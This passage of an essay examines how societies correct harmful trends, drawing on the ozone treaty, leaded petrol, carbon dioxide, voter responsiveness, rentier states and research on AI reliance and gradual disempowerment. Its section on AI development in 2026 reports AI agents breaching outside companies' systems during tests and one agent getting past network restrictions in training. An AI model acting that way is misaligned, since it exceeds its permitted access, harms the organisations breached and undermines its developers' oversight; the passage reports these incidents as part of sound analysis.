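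But Hanson selects the goal because it conflicts with the collapse of civilisation, so it works partly as an alarm. If the expected date kept slipping, people would know that something had gone wrong even if their other values had changed. They could get a similar warning from a fixed floor, such as a minimum standard of health, without aiming at space. Acting on the warning would be hard. Hanson says that two-thirds of firms' efforts to change their culture fail, despite the power of chief executives. In his account, corporate culture stays good on average only because new firms keep arriving, and there is no new humanity to replace this one.

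### A difference of kind that shrinks at the edges

The village could leave D without being able to choose among the rest. People can also choose an outcome without being able to correct course. An archer chooses a target and hits it but cannot redirect the arrow in flight, and villagers who vote to flood their valley for a reservoir may get what they chose and be unable to undo it. Since people can have either ability without the other, correcting and choosing differ in kind.

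Choosing outcomes and correcting course also differ in degree, because goals can rule out more or fewer futures. If a hundred futures are possible, choosing one rules out ninety-nine, while refusing the worst rules out only one. A group that refuses fifty is somewhere in between. When a pilot's engines fail within reach of a single runway, avoiding a crash and choosing where to land become the same decision. People who want to avoid a few disasters that nearly everyone dreads therefore need far less agreement than they would to choose a single future. People who find most possible futures intolerable need almost as much agreement to correct course as to choose an outcome.

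## How well societies have corrected course so far

Hardly anyone wanted to lose the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so governments could agree to stop damaging it while disagreeing about almost everything else. Their treaty is the best evidence that humanity can correct its course, but one success shows little about how reliably it can do so. Leaded petrol and carbon dioxide are useful comparisons because they have also harmed people worldwide as a side effect of things people wanted.

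### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the danger in 1975 (WMO, 2025). The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Other uses kept growing, and in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring.

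Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 on a strong suspicion that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone losses. The aircraft measurements that firmly tied the losses to CFCs came out only after the signing, though Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) presents the agreement as a response to the losses. The first version of the treaty was weak. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, so chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising. Governments strengthened it in 1990 and 1992, when the science was clearer and chemical firms had found substitutes.

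They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Secretariat. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.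 The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the Antarctic recovery slightly later, in the 2070s. WMO and the UN Environment Programme plan to release the next full report, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), at the end of the year.

In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. That result depends on CFC production continuing to grow by about 3 per cent a year, but even much slower growth would have done great damage.

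The trend can't be judged from a single year. The Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Anyone who had only those two measurements would conclude that the treaty was failing. The US government's atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), attributed the change to an unusually powerful ring of polar winds. One of its NASA partners added that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000, which works out at roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

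Societies have to keep measuring a problem long after they have acted on it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, even though governments had reported almost no production. Other scientists traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

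A similar gap now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also covers. In November 2026 the treaty's members responded by encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily and asking for more analysis. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few, so they made no decision on the stations. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization had warned that it was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

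The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because its drafters expected only 0.5 per cent of this material to escape and thought that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that these emissions would stay negligible. Members can still amend the treaty, so the exemption, if it is a mistake, is correctable in Collingridge's sense.

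### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s American engineers discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 a scientist in the US Public Health Service warned that the additive could endanger the public. Petrol stations began selling leaded petrol the next year. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive, and New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol.

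The bans did not last. A government committee examined drivers and garage workers for a few months and reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for prohibition. It asked for further research, most of which the lead industry funded for the next four decades. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead occurred naturally in the body and was harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged him, arguing that people in industrial countries carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

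In 1971 West Germany passed a law limiting lead in petrol, and in 1973 the United States issued rules to reduce it. Health was only one of the reasons. American carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins them, so new cars would have needed unleaded petrol even if lead were harmless to people.

The reduction of lead in American petrol is a good example of a control loop. A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in the use of lead in petrol. The American government had been considering looser limits, but after seeing this evidence it cut the permitted amount by about 90 per cent from 1986. The median level in the blood of children under six has fallen by about 95 per cent since the late 1970s, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

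Other countries took much longer. Almost all low- and middle-income countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign to end its use. Algeria was the last to stop, in 2021.

A country can reverse a harmful trend without undoing the harm already done. Lead permanently damages young children's brains, so someone who grew up beside a busy road in 1970 gained little from the 1973 rules on leaded petrol. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol, or about 2.6 each. They used blood tests for some years and reconstructed blood lead levels for others, and they treated the IQ loss per unit of lead as known.

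### Carbon dioxide

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal would eventually warm the planet, but he expected people to enjoy the warmth. In 1965, scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide might change the climate in harmful ways by the end of the century.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. It set targets only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country submits a plan, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, put carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, a record and about two-thirds more than in 1990.

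Even so, countries have changed the trend. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for the UN climate summit of November 2026, compares some projections from before the Paris Agreement, of more than 4°C of warming, with the roughly 2.6°C expected if countries fully carry out their current plans. The lower figure depends on promises, and the hosts of a summit have reasons to present progress generously. But Britain's emissions are already about half of what they were in 1990, and solar power has become cheap enough to spread without much encouragement.

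The COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, rejected the draft. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. The European Union, Britain and several of the most vulnerable countries refused a text that did not mention fossil fuels and no longer specified how much money would go to helping poorer countries adapt. The United States had left the Paris Agreement in January and sent no delegation. War in Iran and a jump in oil prices had also led many governments to put energy security first. The negotiators mostly agreed on the facts, since even the rejected text included the expectation that warming would pass 1.5°C within a few years, but they could not agree on what to do and who should pay.

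Rising carbon dioxide levels are also harder to reverse than they look, because the gas accumulates in the atmosphere and no government has a cheap way to remove it. If emissions fell by a tenth tomorrow and stayed at that level, the amount in the atmosphere would keep rising, only more slowly.

### How long each correction took

A correction lag starts when the harmful trend does, so it helps to separate the years before the first clear warning from the years after it.

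| | Ozone-depleting substances | Leaded petrol | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend begins | About 1930 | 1923 | Nineteenth century |
| First warning | 1974 | 1922 | 1965 |
| First lasting national measure | 1978 (American ban on most CFC sprays) | 1971 (West German limit) | 1990 (Finnish carbon tax) |
| First binding global treaty | 1987 | None | 1997, with targets for rich countries only |
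| Measured reversal | Levels over Antarctica fall after about 2000 | Lead in Americans' blood falls from 1976 | None worldwide |
| Size of the change | 99.5 per cent phased out | About 95 per cent less lead in young American children's blood | Expected warming down from over 4°C to about 2.6°C, if countries keep their promises |
| What helped | Substitutes, and few producers | Catalytic converters and blood tests | Cheaper solar and wind power |
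| What got in the way | Doubts about the science, and industry resistance | Research that the industry paid for | Dependence on fossil fuels, and disputes over who pays |
| Warning to effective action | 13 years | 49 years | 61 years so far |
| Correction lag | 57 years | 48 years | More than 150 years so far |

Some of these dates are debatable. The table counts the 1987 treaty as the first effective action on ozone because the earlier spray bans only slowed the growth of CFCs. For lead, it uses West Germany's law, which didn't protect children in other places, such as Lagos. For carbon dioxide, it counts no action as effective yet. If Kyoto counted, the time from warning to action would be 32 years instead of 61.

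The two completed lags were similar in length but had different causes. With CFCs, 44 of the 57 years passed before anyone knew of the danger, so earlier science could have shortened the lag by decades. With lead, the warning came before the first sale, and people spent all 48 years arguing about it, waiting or ignoring it. Better measurement would have helped there only by ending the argument sooner, as the blood tests eventually did.

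These cases also bear on Murphy's claim that a society which gives up a useful technology loses to its rivals. The Montreal Protocol addressed this problem by having its members stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join lost markets and supplies. Substitutes also kept the sacrifice small, since no one had to give up refrigerators. The case therefore does not show that humanity could abandon a technology that gave its users a large and lasting advantage. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions is a harder test, and people have mostly succeeded at it where a replacement became cheap.

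### The public as a thermostat

Governments negotiated these treaties with little involvement from most people. Political scientists have used opinion polls to study the separate question of whether citizens can make their governments change course.

Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that voters react to policy much as a thermostat reacts to the temperature of a room. His model is short:

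R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it gets, and R is its demand for more. Suppose the public wants 100 spent on defence and the government spends 80, so R is 20. If spending rises to 95, R falls to 5, even though the public still wants 100. If spending reaches 110, R becomes −10 and people call for cuts.

Wlezien tested this on a large American survey that has asked since the early 1970s whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He compared answers up to 1991 with the money Congress had approved for defence and for social programmes. When spending rose, demand for further increases fell, as the model predicts. For defence, he also accounted for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, since a more frightening enemy could raise the amount of spending they wanted.

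In 1980, for example, about 56 per cent of Americans in that survey thought the country spent too little on defence. Annual defence spending then rose from about $134 billion to about $253 billion over five years, and by 1985 only about 14 per cent still thought it was too low.

This is good evidence that a large public can notice what its government is doing and change what it asks for in response, even though most voters could not name a single figure in the budget. Correction also requires the government to respond, and Wlezien's later work on defence found that spending tended to follow public demand. But spending is easy for voters to follow because politicians and newspapers talk about it constantly. The model is less useful for trends that no government decides, such as a slow shift of work from people to machines. No minister announces an annual figure for that, so voters have nothing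 to compare with what they want.

### Whose wishes count

A government may also respond to only some of its citizens. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined whose wishes best predicted American policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and among those at the 90th percentile. They also scored the positions of major interest groups, then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

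When Gilens and Page considered the wishes of middle-income people alone, those wishes seemed to predict policy. When they added the wishes of affluent people and interest groups to the same statistical model, the effect of middle-income people's wishes almost vanished, while the other two groups each kept a substantial effect. The government adopted about 18 per cent of proposed changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four-fifths supported.

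Gilens and Page also found strong resistance to change in US policy. When 80 per cent of the public wanted a policy change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. This is perhaps the more worrying finding for corrective capacity, because correcting course usually means changing a policy.

The main finding has had serious critics. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien pointed out that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) simulated the statistical test behind the finding and concluded that it could badly underestimate the influence of the middle. The two groups want such similar things that small errors in measuring their wishes make it hard to tell which group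 the government is following.

Gilens replied that agreement is not influence. If middle-income people get what they want only because richer people also want it, they will stop getting it when the two groups disagree. They would then be in the position of Pettit's slave with a kind master. The reply is sound, but middle-income people still got their way in 47 per cent of the disputed cases, a good deal more than a powerless group would expect. Ordinary Americans therefore seem to have some power to correct their government, and wealthier ones probably have more, though these data can't settle how much more. None of the studies covers poorer countries or dictatorships, where citizens usually have less power.

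### Sharks, floods and blame

Popper's defence of democracy assumed that voters can tell when a policy has failed. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for Realists*, argued that voters often punish governments for things no government could control. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks on the New Jersey coast in July 1916, which killed four people and drove away tourists. They compared that November's presidential vote with the 1912 vote and estimated that the attacks cost Woodrow Wilson, the sitting president, about three percentage points in the beach counties.

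They also studied the weather over the twentieth century and found that the president's party did worse in places that had been too dry or too wet. They estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because of such weather. If voters dismiss good governments because of droughts and keep bad ones because the weather was fine, the threat of dismissal gives a government less reason to behave well.

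In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall gathered data on every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States and the county results of every presidential election from 1872 to 2012. They found little evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. Achen and Bartels's New Jersey result also became smaller and less certain when Fowler and Hall made other reasonable choices about which counties and elections to compare. Achen and Bartels replied that most attacks were isolated accidents, while those of 1916 caused a panic that ruined a summer's business.

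That answer is plausible, but it means the claim about sharks depends on evidence from one state in one year. The evidence on weather is broader but harder to interpret, because a government can respond to a drought by sending aid or building reservoirs, and voters may be judging how well it responded.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. Voters who behave this way can correct a harm once they feel it, but if a trend becomes irreversible before it hurts them much, they would reward the government for acting only when it was too late.

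### AI development in 2026

All of these cases are in the past, and their outcomes are known. The attempts to restrain AI development in 2026 are still unresolved, and they show what noticing, deciding and intervening look like as they happen.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The Hugging Face breach went unnoticed for days, and the breaches by Anthropic's models for up to several months.

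Both companies then suspended some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters later reported that the company had shelved a release planned for October.

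The pauses delayed the companies and probably cost them money. But each company chose its own pause and could end it when it liked, so the public depended on the companies' goodwill.

Others tried to arrange a slowdown that would bind more than one company. Industry employees made their case in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. A company can adopt outside evaluators on its own, but the other two measures needed everyone's agreement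 and had not received it.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. An official with a staff may help the government notice trouble, but neither the accord nor the appointment limits how fast companies develop more capable systems.

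The pauses also did not reverse the wider trend. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. Expecting a reversal within three months would be unfair, since governments needed 13 years to act on CFCs. But in the delay model, a faster trend can make an otherwise safe lag fatal, and AI systems have been improving much faster than CFCs built up.

The pauses also concerned a different danger from gradual disempowerment. Agents had broken out of their limits, which alarmed their makers and left them with a specific party to apologise to. Gradual disempowerment can happen through a steady handover of work, without any such escape. Anthropic has measured one such handover. In a September 2026 post, it reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per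 cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figures need an outside check. If they are even roughly right, people noticed a handover while it was happening and nobody had decided to stop it. Many of those involved presumably do not think it is harmful.

### Failures that leave no records

People retell the ozone story partly because it went well, and its fame can make successful correction look more common than it is. Suppose 70 villages have falling water tables. In 40, the villagers ration water in time. In the other 30, the wells turn salty, everyone leaves, and the village records are lost. A historian who visits the surviving villages will find 40 successes in 40 attempts, although the true success rate was 57 per cent.

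Societies have left plenty of evidence of their smaller irreversible failures because people survived to describe them. In 1857 an Ohio Senate committee decided that passenger pigeons were so numerous that they needed no protection. The last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. If an irreversible failure led to human extinction, no one would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it can lead people to underestimate how often such disasters occur. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for it, but humanity's survival does not by itself show that people are good at preventing their own extinction.

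Survival was also partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have based its gases on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine it used. He thought a catastrophic ozone hole would then have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before chemists understood why. The same institutions, acting with the same skill, would have failed to prevent it.

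There is also a bias in the opposite direction. People who notice a problem very early may correct it with so little effort that nobody remembers it, so a list of famous cases leaves it out. Engineers and inspectors, for example, fix faults every day that would have grown into disasters. But most of these corrections concern a single bridge or medicine, so they are weak evidence of how well societies correct trends on the scale of the world economy.

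The evidence shows that humanity has sometimes been able to correct course, as it did with CFCs. Each country could phase out leaded petrol on its own, but most did so decades later than they could have. Countries have shown that they can slow the rise in carbon dioxide, but not yet that they can reverse it. Overall, humanity has probably been slow to correct global trends, and best able to do so where the remedy was cheap.

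People have never shared the ability to correct course equally. A few rich countries and chemical companies could settle most of the CFC problem. A majority of American voters can usually change the direction of spending, but may get less of what they want when the wealthy disagree. In 2000, children in much of Africa and Asia were still breathing lead, years after other countries had ended the same harm, and their parents mostly lacked the power to end it.

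## What the ability to correct depends on, and what AI would change

People with little formal power can still make a government change course if it needs something that only they can provide. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin and declared a new German government. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not pay him. His troops could not run the ministries they occupied, and he gave up within five days.

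Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence may do even more than elections to keep states serving their people. If so, AI could weaken people's ability to correct course even if voting laws stayed the same.

### Power that comes from being needed

Implicit alignment is the tendency of societal systems to serve people because those systems need people's labour, taxes, skill and cooperation. A state needs money, soldiers, officials and a working economy. People supply all of these and can withhold them if they are treated badly, so even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has a reason to keep them fairly healthy, educated and content.

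Each group can refuse in its own way. Millions of people in Britain did not pay the poll tax introduced in 1989 and 1990, and the government soon replaced it. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers.

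Firms depend on people as workers and as customers. Roughly 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70 per cent of GDP is consumer spending. Most customers can spend because they or someone in their household can do useful work. If AI did that work instead, people would lose the threat of striking and much of their power as buyers at the same time.

AI could weaken a government's incentive to give in to strikers. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxing people's work. Half the workforce goes on strike over a demand that would cost 15 a year to meet. The strike costs the government 40 a year, so it gives in. Now suppose AI has doubled revenue to 200, but only 20 comes from people's work. The same strike costs 10, which is less than the cost of meeting the demand, so a government that cares only about revenue will wait it out, even though it could afford the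 concession more easily than before.

Implicit alignment requires that people are not only needed but also able to refuse without suffering too much for it. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, but used violence to stop them from withholding their labour. Other things can also protect people, as the case of pensioners suggests, so the worry also depends on laws, votes and sympathy being too weak to protect people who are no longer needed.

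Paying everyone an income would replace lost wages but not lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would shift the burden onto the state. People would depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already need little money from their citizens because they rely largely on outside income, such as revenue from oil exports. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its people. Researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic.

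In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, even after accounting for income and other differences. Relying on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy. Ross also found some support for two explanations. Oil governments can discourage dissent with low taxes and generous spending, and they can pay for stronger security forces.

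Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) thought such comparisons might mislead. A country with weak institutions may rely on oil because it failed to develop other industries, and it may be a dictatorship for reasons unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* they followed 168 countries from as early as 1800 until 2006 and looked at what happened within each country as its reliance on oil and minerals changed. They found that growing reliance did not make countries more authoritarian, and in some tests it was associated with slightly more democracy.

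Comparing countries with each other can lead to a different conclusion than following one country over time. Suppose a country scores 3 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a country without oil scores 7. The two countries differ by 4 points, although the first country's score didn't change after it found oil. But if the second country also started at 3, oil may have stopped the first from improving. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by comparing oil producers with other countries in their region.

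In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They argued that in the 1970s oil wealth began to make dictatorships less likely to become democracies, because governments took over the industry from foreign companies, which had kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. This fits implicit alignment well, because oil frees a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But much else changed in the 1970s, and splitting the data after someone else has found no pattern makes it easier to find one.

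Oil probably helps dictators stay in power, but the evidence that it brings down established democracies is weak. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, since people in a democracy could set the rules for AI revenue before the government comes to rely on it.

However, oil revenue replaces only taxes. Kuwait still needs people to staff its ministries and police its streets, even if it hires many of them from abroad. AI could eventually do that work too, so a state that relied on AI might need its people much less than any oil state does. The evidence from oil states therefore covers only the part of implicit alignment that comes from a state's need for taxes.

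### Whether people would notice

AI could make a harmful trend harder to see by improving other measures of how society is doing. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, GDP, crime rates and waiting times might improve while people lost influence. None of these figures would measure whether people could still change the economy if they wanted to.

The software that selects people's news can also affect what they notice. In the 2023 experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to one of two feeds for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed reordered posts and added others predicted to hold their attention.

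News organisations wrote about 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of those in the algorithmic one. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists. It also raised the share of conservative posts by about 3 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by about 1, although liberal posts were more common in both feeds. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, about 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic one came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching also made people about 7 percentage points less favourable to Ukraine's president. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other side.

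People who switched the algorithm off did not move in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If this explanation is right, switching the algorithm off does not bring back the feed people had before.

But no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that the effect lasts comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began, and these groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The results also come from one platform, whose owner could change the algorithm at any time. They are good evidence that a feed can change opinions within weeks, but weaker evidence that the change is hard to undo.

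AI can also help people notice problems. Fanny Moffette and colleagues (2021) studied a system that finds newly cleared forest in satellite images and sends out alerts. In African countries, the probability of deforestation fell by about 18 per cent from its earlier level where people had subscribed to the alerts. The researchers found no such effect outside Africa.

Talking to an AI system can also correct false beliefs. In a study by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), about 2,200 Americans each talked with an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. Someone with worse intentions could presumably use the same persuasive ability to make people doubt a true warning.

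### Whether people could still decide well

People who rely on AI advice need some way to tell when it is wrong, which is hard if they can no longer do the work themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how quickly such reliance might begin. In their first experiment, people solved 12 problems with fractions, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who never had it. They also skipped more of them, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

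This gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. After the exclusions, the AI group had lost 6 of its 191 members and the other group 43 of its 163. The other group had therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group had probably kept most of its own.

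A second experiment with 585 people fixed this problem by testing everyone on easy fractions before they could use the AI. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipped problems was too small to rule out chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 76 per cent against 89, and again the people who had lost the AI skipped more questions.

How people used the assistant may matter. In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people with no AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

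All this happened within about 15 minutes, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts until the next day. They present the result as evidence about individual minds that supports the worry about gradual disempowerment. It shows that handing over a task can make people worse at it almost immediately, but skill at fractions is very different from a parliament's ability to govern.

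Evidence from longer use is less controlled but closer to real work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one such growth in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before they started using it. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so some other change over those months may explain the fall. If AI was the cause, experienced doctors lost some of a skill that patients depend on.

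Losing a skill matters most when the automatic system fails. Chin and colleagues mention Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots had to take over when flying was hardest, and they put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. Investigators later called for more training in flying by hand at high altitude.

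*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole institutions. Its theoretical argument starts from a government that pays too much attention to visible emergencies and too little to slow dangers. Each emergency pulls money and experts away from prevention, and officials rely more on AI because human deliberation looks slow. Eventually, the government no longer has people who could challenge the AI's decisions.

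A simple equation describes how this ability to challenge decisions, C, changes each year:

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08·D − 0.09·U)

D is the share of decisions that officials hand over to AI, from 0 to 1. U is 1 if the remaining human skill goes unused and 0 if people use it. If officials hand over every decision and the skill goes unused, C falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo estimates that institutions would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years if the rates of decline are slower.

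C can never increase in this equation, however many new experts a government trains. As long as officials hand over a fixed share of decisions, C will eventually fall below any threshold. The paper treats it as a strong result that this point arrives under every set of rates it tries, but the model mostly assumes the decline it predicts.

The historical check is no better, because its figures conflict. It reports that spending on prevention fell from about 86 per cent of the American federal budget in 2007 to 52 per cent in 2024, but gives the 2007 amount as $150 billion, about a twentieth of the roughly $2.7 trillion the federal government spent that year. The first step of the argument is more believable, since Healy and Malhotra also found that voters reward relief after disasters more than preparation for them. There is not yet good evidence that the resulting loss of expertise would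 be permanent.

AI might also help groups reach decisions. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement that its members might all accept. In tests with people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. However, the groups did not have to act on what they agreed, and agreement usually becomes difficult when people have to act on it.

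Kulveit and colleagues propose better forecasting tools, including conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Suppose a bet pays 100 if unemployment is below 5 per cent in two years. If it trades at 62 on the condition that a law passes and at 48 on the condition that it doesn't, traders think low unemployment is 14 percentage points more likely with the law. This doesn't prove that the law would help, because parliament might be likely to pass it only if the economy were already doing well. The difference in price would then reflect the state of the economy.

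They also propose AI delegates, systems that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with other AI systems. A delegate could read every planning notice in a town and object when a new road threatened its user's street. This would give many more people the editorial role that Pettit describes. But if 10,000 delegates each lodged a careful objection, the planning office might have to use AI to answer them. AI systems would then be arguing on both sides, and residents would need to understand enough of the argument to know whether their side was being heard. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that giving citizens more direct power would be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

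### Whether anyone could act on the decision

A group that has noticed a problem and agreed on a response may still have no way to make anyone listen. People have long used strikes and mass refusal when elections failed, and AI could make both less effective. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI for surveillance and armed force, partly because AI systems do not refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A security force of machines that did whatever their commander wanted would have no equivalent of the Soviet unit that refused orders in 1991. If the commander was the problem, intent alignment would make this worse, because it would make the machines follow the commander's wishes more reliably.

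Making AI refuse clearly illegal orders would restore some of this protection. But someone would have to decide which orders it refuses, and a government planning a coup would have a strong incentive to change that decision.

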